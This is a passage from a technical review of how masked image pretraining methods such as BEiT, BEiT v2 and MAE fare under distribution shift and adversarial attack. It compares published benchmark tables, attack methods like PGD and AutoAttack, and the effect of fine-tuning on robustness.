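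CLIP, which is known for its robustness, differs from ordinary classifiers in its training images, its use of captions instead of class labels, and its contrastive loss, which pairs each image with its caption. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested possible causes of the robustness one at a time. Robustness changed substantially when they replaced ImageNet photographs with captioned pictures from YFCC, a collection of web photographs. They concluded that the choice of training images dominates CLIP's robustness, and that the other factors, including the captions, the loss and the number of images, play "a small or non-existent role". *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) treats the exact cause as an open question, but also reports that comparisons of such models must control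 for the pretraining data.

BEiT v2 does not necessarily inherit this robustness. Peng and colleagues trained both its tokenizer and its transformer only on ImageNet photographs. What CLIP learned from other pictures could affect BEiT v2 only through the features CLIP produces for ImageNet patches. CLIP might produce similar features for a photographed dog's ear and a drawn one, but BEiT v2's pretraining did not include the drawing.

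Two more training runs would help separate the effect of BEiT v2's teacher from the effect of its discrete tokens. One would train BEiT v2 with DINO, which learned only from ImageNet, as its teacher. The other would train the transformer to predict CLIP's continuous features, with no codebook. If only the second model kept BEiT v2's lead over MAE on the shifted sets, the teacher would be the likely cause of that lead.

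Peng and colleagues report results for both kinds of model on ADE20K, a different task in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of a scene. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions.

| Pretraining target, Base model, 300 epochs | ImageNet | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from DINO's features | 84.4% | 49.2% |
| Tokens from CLIP's features | 85.0% | 52.7% |
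| Tokens from CLIP's features, without the summary-vector loss | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| CLIP's continuous features (MVP) | 84.4% | 52.4% |

Changing the teacher from DINO to CLIP added 3.5 points on ADE20K, while MVP, which uses no tokens, did about as well as BEiT v2. The content of the target therefore affected the score, but whether it used tokens made little difference. This is only indirect evidence about robustness, because the models were trained on labelled ADE20K images and get no such training for the shifted test sets.

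More direct evidence comes from a benchmark that includes CLIP's own image network after fine-tuning on ImageNet. To build CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text:

1. They adjusted the generator so that its pictures of 100 classes resembled ImageNet photographs.
2. For each class, they trained small add-ons to the generator that gradually introduce a change. There are 14 changes, such as cartoon style, tattoo style, heavy snow and heavy fog.
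3. They generated each picture at six settings, from no change up to a strength of 2.5.
4. They removed pictures that no longer showed the right class, using similarity scores from CLIP and DINOv2.

This left 192,168 pictures. Because the same picture exists at several strengths, Dünkel and colleagues could find the strength at which each model first fails. Models tended to fail gradually as snow increased but abruptly as pictures turned into cartoons, and the ranking of models sometimes changed with the strength. In the painting style, for example, a plain supervised ViT beat the other designs at low strength but fell behind them at high strength.

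They report mCE and also a relative version, which subtracts the errors a model already makes on unchanged pictures:

relative error = Σ_s (E_s − E_0) / Σ_s (E_s(AlexNet) − E_0(AlexNet))

where E_s is the error rate at strength s. The results below are for Base-size ViTs, as percentages of AlexNet's error, so lower is better.

| Model | mCE | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet only | 56.9 | 92.6 |
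| Supervised, ImageNet-21k first | 46.0 | 72.2 |
| DINO | 41.2 | 67.6 |
| MAE | 38.6 | 73.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 37.9 | 66.9 |
| DINOv2 | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 28.2 | 48.2 |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 42.0 | 23.0 |

(For DINO, Dünkel and colleagues give a relative error of 63.6 in one place and 67.6 in another.)

Fine-tuned CLIP does much better than MAE on both measures, so a CLIP-trained network of BEiT v2's size can be much more robust than MAE without a tokenizer or token prediction. The last row shows why both columns are useful. CLIP without fine-tuning loses less accuracy than MAE as the images change, falling from 87% to 81% while MAE falls from 92% to 78%. But this CLIP model starts with more errors, so its mCE is worse than MAE's.

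The benchmark may favour CLIP somewhat. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to help select the pictures, so a picture that CLIP fails to recognise is more likely to be removed. They also acknowledge that biases from CLIP's training data remain in the generated pictures.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers, but not BEiT or BEiT v2. The most similar model they tested is DINOv2, whose training includes iBOT's task of predicting the clusters of masked patches. DINOv2 did better than MAE, but it was also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains and uses smaller patches, so its score can't be credited to cluster prediction.

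### Other targets on ImageNet alone

Several groups have compared masked pretraining with other methods without involving CLIP. Bachmann, Mizrahi and colleagues (2022), in *MultiMAE*, trained a network to fill in hidden patches of three versions of each image: the photograph, a depth map and a map that labels each region by type. Other trained networks supplied the two maps. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, removed either the low or the high frequencies from each image and trained a network to predict them. They also tried three simpler tasks, in which the network restored images that had been shrunk, blurred or covered with noise. All the models in the table are Base-size ViTs fine-tuned on ImageNet, and "Supervised" means training on labels from the start.

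| Comparison | Model | ImageNet | mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | Supervised | 81.8% | 49.7 | 24.2% | 43.5% | 31.4% |
| | DINO | 83.1% | 45.5 | 35.5% | 48.1% | 35.4% |
| | MoCo v3 | 82.8% | 46.2 | 33.2% | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| | MAE | 83.3% | 51.6 | 35.1% | 49.3% | 35.5% |
| | MultiMAE | 83.3% | 49.1 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 37.1% |
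| Xie, Li and colleagues | Supervised | 81.8% | 48.5 | 28.1% | 44.7% | 32.0% |
| | MAE, 300 epochs | 82.9% | 52.3 | 31.5% | 48.3% | 33.8% |
| | Restore shrunken images | 82.4% | 46.3 | 29.1% | 49.2% | 35.5% |
| | Restore blurred images | 81.7% | 49.2 | 25.3% | 46.9% | 33.2% |
| | Restore noisy images | 82.7% | 47.8 | 30.7% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| | Predict missing waves | 83.1% | 47.5 | 32.7% | 48.6% | 34.8% |

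The two supervised rows have the same clean accuracy, but their ImageNet-A scores differ by almost 4 points. Small differences between comparisons therefore mean little, and even within one comparison, a difference of a point or two could be due to chance.

MAE's weakness on ImageNet-C is more consistent. In both comparisons, MAE beats the supervised model on clean images and on the three natural shifts but has a higher corruption error. *SupMAE* (Liang, Li and Marculescu, 2022) reports the same pattern, with a mean corruption error of 51.7 for MAE and 47.4 for a supervised model. This fits the earlier finding that SimMIM, which also predicts pixels, performs poorly on high-frequency noise. DINO and MoCo v3 have the lowest corruption errors in Bachmann and colleagues' comparison.

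If coarse tokens discourage a network from relying on fine detail, token prediction should help most on ImageNet-C. Peng and colleagues tested BEiT v2 on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but did not report its mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C.

Several of these models do not predict tokens but still have a lower corruption error than MAE. Liang and colleagues kept MAE's pixel target and added a second pretraining task, classifying the image from its visible patches. Clean accuracy stayed at 83.6%, but mCE fell from 51.7 to 48.1 and the ImageNet-R score rose from 48.3% to 51.0%. This gain in effective robustness over MAE came from adding labels for the ImageNet photographs already used in pretraining.

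The model trained to restore shrunken images reverses BEiT's task of predicting coarse tokens from sharp patches. It receives an image that has lost its fine detail and predicts the sharp original. Its mCE of 46.3 is 6 points better than MAE's, and it has the best scores in its group on renditions and sketches. Removing fine detail from a network's input may therefore improve robustness more than removing it from the target. The evidence is mixed, though, because the model trained to restore blurred images also receives input without fine detail, and its mCE of 49.2 is slightly worse than that of supervised training.

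### The original BEiT, and models with more labels

The original BEiT would make a cleaner test than BEiT v2 because DALL-E's tokenizer had no teacher. It is absent from the tables of Bachmann, Xie, Liang and Dünkel, and also from ARES-Bench, the set of 55 models that Liu and colleagues tested. In ARES-Bench, MAE is the only masked model in the comparison of ordinary, undefended ViTs:

| ViT | Training before ImageNet | ImageNet | ObjectNet | mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
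|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 75.8% | 13.2% | 65.7 | 11.4% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Base | MAE | 83.6% | 24.9% | 50.6 | 37.7% | 49.8% | 36.4% | 20.2% |
| Base | ImageNet-21k labels | 84.6% | 27.4% | 42.5 | 44.5% | 56.8% | 43.0% | 22.6% |
| Large | MAE | 85.1% | 27.3% | 43.8 | 50.6% | 60.0% | 46.4% | 24.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21k labels | 85.8% | 30.5% | 34.7 | 56.1% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 30.1% |

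MAE scores far higher than the supervised model in the first row, but that model is a weak baseline. It scores 11% on ImageNet-A, while the supervised models in the previous table, which have the same size and a clean accuracy of 81.8%, score 24% to 28%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that pretraining on ImageNet-21k gives better natural robustness than MAE because it uses more data, but clean accuracy also explains much of the difference. On a line drawn through the results of the two MAE models, a model with 84.6% clean accuracy would score about 46% on ImageNet-A, 57% on ImageNet-R and 43% on ImageNet-Sketch. The Base model pretrained with ImageNet-21k labels scored 44.5%, 56.8% and 43.0%, and the Large model is also within about a point of the line on all three. On ImageNet-C, however, both ImageNet-21k models do clearly better than the line predicts, which again suggests that MAE is particularly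 weak on corrupted images.

According to Hugging Face's *timm documentation*, the timm library of image models publishes results on shifted test sets for every model with pretrained weights. But BEiT exists in versions with very different training, which matters to anyone looking up a score. Peng and colleagues list 85.2% clean accuracy for a Base BEiT that used ImageNet-21k for both pretraining and an extra round of labelled fine-tuning, and 83.2% for the version trained on ImageNet alone.

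The line through Peng and colleagues' two MAE models gives the scores to expect if token prediction adds no robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts. The version of BEiT trained on ImageNet alone would then score about 33% on ImageNet-A, 46% on ImageNet-R and 33% on ImageNet-Sketch. The version with ImageNet-21k labels would score about 50%, 56% and 42%. A score of 45% on ImageNet-A would therefore be well above the expected value for the first version but below it for the second.

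## Do these models withstand adversarial perturbations better?

BEiT is less fragile than MAE under small adversarial perturbations, but about as fragile as a ViT trained on labels from the start. The main evidence comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023), in which Huang, Dong and colleagues attacked five fine-tuned Base models. None of the five is robust in practice, since an attacker who changes each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range can make each model misclassify more than 99% of test photographs.

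### Budgets, PGD and AutoAttack

An attack budget combines a measure of the change to an image with a limit ε on its size. Under the l∞ measure, no pixel value may change by more than ε, so a budget of 1/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value by at most one brightness step. Under the l2 measure, used in the CIFAR-10 attacks of Ilyas and colleagues, ε limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

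The one-step recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, called FGSM, computes the slope of the error once and moves every pixel value by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slope after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_t, y)))

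Here α is the step size and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 1 and a step of 0.4, three upward steps would give 100.4, 100.8 and 101.2, and Π cuts the last value back to 101. If the slope changes sign along the way, PGD can reverse direction, which FGSM cannot do.

Robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted change to each image. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. For a Base-size MAE and perturbations of up to 1/255, *AEMIM* (2024), by Xiang, Liu and colleagues, reports 42.8% accuracy under FGSM, while Huang and colleagues measured 1.9% under 20 steps of PGD.

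PGD can be misleading too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. The slope of that loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the correct class's score before the softmax is at least 200 higher than every other class's, each other class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which is rounded to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The slope is then zero as well, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Dividing all the scores by 10 leaves every answer unchanged but makes the model attackable again.

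Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if it survives them all:

- Two versions of PGD adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
- FAB is a different attack that also uses the model's slopes.
- Square Attack uses no slopes. It tries up to 5,000 changes per image and looks only at the model's outputs.

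In its basic form, the scale-free loss is −(z_y − z_r)/(z_1 − z_3), where z_y is the correct class's score, z_r is the highest score among the other classes, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two classes score 7 and 5, the loss is −3/5, and it stays the same if those scores become 1,000, 700 and 500.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published defences and found that 13 of them had robust accuracy over 10 points lower than reported. Two years earlier, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had found that seven of nine defences at one conference relied on making gradients useless to an attacker.

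AutoAttack is slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on an H100 graphics processor to run it on 1,000 images with one large, heavily defended model. Results also depend on the perturbation budget. Two published studies disagreed over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the studies' different budgets and recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets.

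### Five Base models under attack

Huang and colleagues compared a supervised ViT-B/16 with four pretrained models of the same design: MoCo v3, BEiT, PeCo and MAE. They say the masked models all had 800 epochs of pretraining, followed by 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. They attacked the fine-tuned models because a pretrained network without a classifier has no class predictions to attack.

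| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

With a budget of 0.5/255, a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store, PGD leaves MAE with little more than half of BEiT's accuracy. MAE's clean accuracy is slightly higher than BEiT's, so the gap is not due to MAE being a worse classifier in general. BIM, a close relative of PGD, gives results within 0.3 points of PGD's for every model, and MAE is again last under a version with momentum.

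BEiT, however, scores lower than the supervised model under PGD (by 1.2 points at 0.5/255 and 1.9 at 1/255) and AutoAttack (by 1.6 points at 0.5/255). Under C&W, which balances the size of the perturbation against the attack's success, BEiT scores higher, at 21.6% compared with 18.6% for the supervised model and 5.9% for MAE.

PeCo beats the supervised model by five points under PGD at 0.5/255, which makes it look more robust than BEiT, but it falls two points behind the supervised model under AutoAttack at the same budget. PeCo's perceptual tokens may have made errors harder for PGD to find without making them rarer. MoCo v3, which predicts neither tokens nor pixels, beats the supervised model under both attacks, so a pretrained model can avoid MAE's extra fragility without a codebook. Huang and colleagues attribute MoCo v3's advantage to the strong image alterations used in contrastive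 training.

The l2 results are more favourable to BEiT. Huang and colleagues set the budgets for PGD, BIM and the momentum attack at 0.001 and 0.005 times the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 0.39 and 1.94 for a 224 by 224 image with three colour channels. They used budgets of 0.2 and 0.3 for AutoAttack. Since each attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, the last two columns of the table show the lowest score from the three simpler attacks.

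| Model | AutoAttack, 0.2 | AutoAttack, 0.3 | Lowest of three, 0.39 | Lowest of three, 1.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.7% | 4.3% | 39.3% | 0.2% |
| MoCo v3 | 20.9% | 7.8% | 46.4% | 0.2% |
| BEiT | 19.2% | 6.8% | 40.8% | 0.7% |
| PeCo | 15.9% | 4.9% | 41.5% | 1.2% |
| MAE | 5.9% | 1.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% |

Under AutoAttack, BEiT beats the supervised model by 5.5 and 2.5 points at the two perturbation budgets. This is the best evidence in BEiT's favour, though MoCo v3 does slightly better. The simpler attacks are unreliable here. Even with nearly twice AutoAttack's smaller budget, they leave the supervised model with almost three times the accuracy it has under AutoAttack. Their results also conflict at the largest budget, where BEiT beats the supervised model under PGD (4.6% against 0.2%) but loses to it under BIM (15.8% against 20.8%).

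MAE is last or tied for last in every test, under both measures. Whether BEiT is more robust than the supervised model depends on the attack and on how the budget is measured. Token prediction therefore avoids a weakness that MAE has, but the evidence is mixed on whether it adds robustness beyond ordinary supervised training.

### Is high-frequency detail to blame?

Huang and colleagues argue that predicting raw pixels makes MAE depend on medium and high frequencies, where adversarial perturbations mostly lie. They test this in two ways.

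The first test removed high frequencies from ImageNet photographs by splitting each image into waves with a Fourier transform, discarding the waves above a chosen frequency, and turning the rest back into an image with the inverse transform. MAE classified the filtered photographs less accurately than BEiT, PeCo and the supervised model did. This agrees with the earlier finding that SimMIM, which also predicts pixels, is sensitive to high-frequency noise.

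They then measured how sensitive each model's error is to each frequency, using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which also splits an image into waves. If D is the matrix of the transform and c = Dx is the list of wave strengths in image x, then for the standard orthonormal version

∇_c J = D ∇ₓ J

The resulting map shows the frequencies present in the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. MAE's map is brighter than the others at medium and high frequencies. But PGD builds its perturbation from the same gradient, so the map is partly a restatement of the attack's success. The filtering test is better evidence because it involves no attack.

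Liu and colleagues provide some independent support. For each image a model classified correctly, they found the narrowest band of low frequencies that preserved the correct answer. Models hardened against attack needed narrower bands on average than ordinary models. Robustness and reliance on low frequencies are therefore correlated, although hardening could produce both without one causing the other.

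Huang and colleagues built a defence based on this explanation, and its results are also consistent with it. They grouped the training images into 1,000 clusters and learned one pattern per cluster that helps the classifier. At test time, they added the nearest cluster's pattern to the image's medium and high frequencies. With perturbations of size 1/255, MAE's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 69.3% under PGD and from 0.0% to 15.9% under AutoAttack. When they added patterns to the low and medium frequencies instead, accuracy under PGD was only 2.6%.

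The gap between 69.3% and 15.9% shows how much PGD can overstate a defence's robustness. The step that chooses the nearest cluster is not differentiable, so PGD cannot account for its effect. When a differentiable version replaced it, accuracy fell to 53.8% under PGD and was 14.0% under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robustness does not come from obfuscated gradients. Some of the 69.3% evidently did, but an improvement of about 14 points remains under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

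### The last three layers

Another analysis compares each layer's features for a clean image with those for its attacked version. The difference is similar for BEiT, PeCo and MAE in the first nine of the 12 layers, but much larger for MAE in the last three. Huang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning has to change MAE's last layers more because the pixels MAE learns to predict in pretraining are further from class labels than tokens are.

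That explanation has two weaknesses. First, BEiT's last layers also specialise in its pretraining task, so fine-tuning has to change them too. Second, the deviation may be a result of the attack's success, because a model whose answer changes must end up with different features near its output, and MAE's answer changes more often. Shrivastava and colleagues found the same link between wrong answers and displaced features in blurred images. Comparing the models only on images where the attack fooled all of them, or none of them, would help separate cause from effect.

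Huang and colleagues also call MAE a more "homogeneous" learner. Its adversarial perturbations are spread more evenly over the image, with an average variance of 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.69 × 10⁻⁴ for BEiT and 1.77 × 10⁻⁴ for the supervised model. In both BEiT and MAE, the patch vectors resemble the summary vector more than they do in the supervised model. This similarity is unlikely to be the main cause of MAE's fragility, because BEiT has it too and is not as fragile.

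### Differences besides the target

Besides their targets, MAE and BEiT differ in how much of the image they hide and how they use mask embeddings, and either difference could affect robustness.

The length of pretraining may differ too. Huang and colleagues report 800 epochs for all the masked models, but their MAE has a clean accuracy of 83.6%, whereas Xiang and colleagues list 83.3% for 800 epochs and 83.6% for 1,600. Huang and colleagues used the pretrained weights from MAE's official repository in their defence experiments, so their MAE may have trained for twice the stated time. Longer pretraining probably doesn't explain its fragility, because when Xiang and colleagues attacked both versions with FGSM at 1/255, accuracy was 42.8% for the 1,600-epoch model and 42.6% for the 800-epoch one.

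Fine-tuning is a more serious concern. Huang and colleagues note that MAE often uses a larger layer-wise decay rate than BEiT and PeCo, so fine-tuning can change its pretrained layers more. With BEiT's ratio of 0.65 between neighbouring layers' learning rates, a layer ten places below the top learns at 1.3% of the top layer's rate. With a ratio of 0.75, it learns at 5.6%. If MAE was fine-tuned on such a schedule, its early layers could have changed more, which might partly explain the fragility. This explains the last three layers less well, though, since the third layer from the top would learn at 42% of the top rate with a ratio of 0.65 and 56% with 0.75. Fine-tuning each model with the other's schedule would show whether the schedule is responsible.

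### Changing MAE's target

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing the target alone when they trained a variant of MAE with a perceptual loss, weighted equally with the usual pixel error. The loss compares the original image and the reconstruction using features from layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of a small pretrained ViT. Unlike in PeCo, the loss trains the transformer directly, without tokens.

| Model, attacked at 1/255 | Clean | PGD | Momentum attack | AutoAttack |
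|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 83.6% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| MAE with perceptual loss | 83.9% | 9.3% | 15.1% | 2.3% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | 81.8% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 0.1% |

The extra loss brings MAE up to the supervised model's level under PGD. Under AutoAttack it scores only 2.3%, but that is higher than any of the five original models. The masking and architecture are unchanged, so the change of target probably accounts for much of the improvement.

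This supports the claim that pixel targets cause the extra fragility. It weakens the case for discrete tokens as the way to reduce it, because the variant still predicts pixels and its additional target is continuous. The variant also learns from the small ViT, and this may matter more than removing fine detail. On two smaller datasets, the perceptual loss raised accuracy under PGD at 4/255 by only 3.2 points (textures) and 1.2 points (bird species).

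### Later tests

Recent comparisons provide little evidence about how models pretrained by token prediction perform under strong attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) included BEiT and BEiT v2 among the 36 models tested in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, but their attacks don't use gradients or limit the size of the change. The attacks draw geometric masks over images, paste in objects, and apply the corruptions and art styles of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. On average, they changed 28.4% of self-supervised models' correct answers and 34.3% of supervised models' correct answers. The study also doesn't compare BEiT fairly with MAE, because MAE was tested with only a linear classifier trained on frozen features.

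*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) does use PGD, on Base models pretrained with DINO and MoCo v3. DINO retains 57.9% accuracy and MoCo v3 45.1% under one PGD setting, and 8.6% and 1.1% under another. The C&W attack reduces both to zero. As Huang and colleagues also found, the difference between pretraining methods is clearest under mild attacks and disappears under severe ones. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacks the tokenizers themselves, but a fine-tuned BEiT no longer contains a tokenizer.

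### What training against attacks achieves

Adversarial training improves robustness by far more than any choice of prediction target. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as

min_θ E[max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y)]

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD searches for the permitted change to each training image that raises the error most, and training then lowers the error on the changed image. BEiT's pretraining and fine-tuning don't include this search, so neither directly trains the network to keep its predictions stable under small changes to an image.

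*Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that needs less compute. It keeps MAE's architecture and pixel target but adds random noise to the input instead of hiding patches. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model had 31.7% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for MAE, but AutoAttack reduced both to zero. Learning to remove noise during pretraining therefore didn't make the fine-tuned classifier robust.

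Pretraining helped much more when You and colleagues also kept the decoder, which engineers normally discard. Their defence adds fresh noise to each incoming image, removes it with the pretrained encoder and decoder, and passes the cleaned image to the classifier. Noise with a standard deviation of 70 brightness steps swamps a perturbation of 4 steps, and the decoder removes most of both. A similar defence using MAE, which hides patches and fills them in instead of adding and removing noise, cut clean accuracy to 45.0% and accuracy under AutoAttack to only 2.6%.

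The following results are for Base ViTs attacked at 4/255, four to eight times the budgets Huang and colleagues used. The last row comes from *MIMIR* (2023), by Xu, Yu and colleagues, who combined masked pretraining on attacked images with adversarial fine-tuning.

| Training and defence | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| Denoising pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.6% | 0.0% |
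| The same, with decoder kept, noise of 70 | 78.7% | 23.2% |
| The same, with decoder kept, noise of 140 | 70.7% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial training from scratch, 20 epochs | 57.0% | 19.5% |
| MAE, then adversarial training, 20 epochs | 69.7% | 34.6% |
| MIMIR, then adversarial training, 300 epochs | 76.3% | 54.3% |

The denoising defence matches the short adversarial training and lets users trade clean accuracy for robustness by changing the amount of noise. But it does far worse than the longer training in the last row, and You and colleagues acknowledge that newer adversarial training does better. All the robust models lose at least four points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on many shifted test sets, as Liu and colleagues showed.

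Using attacks only in pretraining improves robustness much less. Xiang and colleagues trained MAE to reconstruct clean images from both attacked and ordinary images. They chose perturbations that moved the encoder's features as far as possible, and gave attacked images separate normalisation weights, which they dropped before fine-tuning. Under PGD at about 0.5/255, the resulting model had 16.0% accuracy, compared with 11.9% for MAE. Huang and colleagues used a similar method, but chose perturbations that increased the reconstruction loss. This raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 1.9% to 8.4%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was still 0.0%.

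MAE was the most fragile of the five models after ordinary fine-tuning, but this disadvantage can also disappear with adversarial fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues gave Small ViTs the same brief adversarial fine-tuning from several starting points. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy was 31.4% without pretraining, 33.7% after ordinary supervised pretraining, 35.6% after MAE and 37.2% after their own method. MAE's pixel prediction was thus a better starting point than supervised pretraining when fine-tuning was adversarial.

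## Does discarding the tokenizer before fine-tuning cost robustness?

Nobody has shown that discarding the tokenizer before fine-tuning reduces robustness. Mao and colleagues argued that BEiT, which no longer uses discrete tokens during fine-tuning, "can still overfit the non-robust nuisances in the pixel tokens" at that stage. They made this argument in passing while comparing BEiT with their own model, and reported no robustness test of BEiT in their main experiments or appendix. Studies of other models show that fine-tuning can substantially reduce robustness to distribution shift, but it is much less clear that BEiT was especially robust before fine-tuning.

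The argument needs four things to be true:

1. A visual token changes little when the pixels change slightly.
2. Learning to predict tokens makes the transformer similarly stable.
3. Fine-tuning on raw pixels removes that stability.
4. Keeping the tokens would have prevented the loss.

### What BEiT loses with its tokenizer

BEiT's transformer received raw pixels throughout pretraining, so the tokenizer never filtered fine detail out of its input. Discarding the tokenizer removes the loss that rewarded correct token predictions but leaves the transformer's weights unchanged. Any stability that BEiT gained from this loss is still in those weights when fine-tuning begins, so a drop in robustness would have to come from how fine-tuning changes them.

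### Stable targets and stable networks

Small perturbations can change discrete tokens near the borders between codebook entries, although Mao and colleagues describe the tokens as invariant under such perturbations. Experiments are needed to determine how often an attacker can exploit those borders.

Even perfectly stable tokens would not guarantee a stable transformer. Class labels are stable, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after an invisible change to its pixels. Yet a small attack removed most of the accuracy of the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on such labels. That network was trained to be correct only on the training images, not on small perturbations of them. BEiT's pretraining has the same gap, because it does not search for small changes that would spoil the token predictions.

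Token prediction could still help indirectly, by rewarding the transformer less for learning fine detail than pixel prediction does. The best evidence would come from testing the pretrained model. Huang and colleagues attacked only fine-tuned models, but an experimenter could also perturb the visible patches given to a pretrained BEiT with its prediction head still attached and count how many of the predicted tokens change.

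### How fine-tuning distorts features

There is better evidence that fine-tuning removes robustness, though for other models. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) use linear networks to explain the mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

Suppose the correct answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the model computes v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b is the pretrained feature and v is the output layer, or "head". Pretraining has found b = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the right direction, so setting v = 5 gives the correct answer. However, x₂ is zero in all the training examples.

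- Linear probing keeps b fixed and learns v = 5. The model then computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, which is correct everywhere.
- Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together. It leaves b₂ alone, because x₂ is always zero and so provides no slope to follow. With very small steps, training ends at about v = 1.68 and b₁ = 1.78. Their product is 3, so the model fits the training data perfectly, but it now computes 3x₁ + 1.34x₂.

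For the unfamiliar input (0, 1), the correct answer is 4 and the fine-tuned model gives 1.34. Its head has adapted to a feature that changed for the training inputs but not for the others. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and they prove a general version for linear networks:

√(shifted error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

In this bound, w is the correct set of weights and k is the number of features. σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in their least varied direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. φ measures how far the head starts from the correct one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. With σ = 1, the bound in the example is 0.56, and the actual error is 2.66.

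The bound holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid it. However, it is uninformative if the head starts out correct (φ = 0) or if the pretrained features are poor (large ε). The first exception suggests training the head alone before fine-tuning everything. In the example, v would then start at 5 and the training error would be zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten distribution shifts. Four of them used a Base-size ViT that CLIP had pretrained and that they then trained on ImageNet:

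| Test set | Fine-tuned | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% |

Over all ten shifts, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, linear probing 66.2%, and linear probing followed by fine-tuning 68.9%. Even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen by accuracy on the shifted images, which a practitioner could not normally do, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

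Their measurements of the features agree less closely with the theory. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts that the unfamiliar kinds move less, but in the linear model features in missing directions don't move at all, while here the features of unfamiliar kinds moved almost as far as those of familiar ones.

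### Whether BEiT has such features to lose

The advantage of frozen features depends on their quality. When Kumar and colleagues switched to an older MoCo checkpoint that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning outperformed linear probing on the unfamiliar animals, 71% to 66%, reversing the earlier result.

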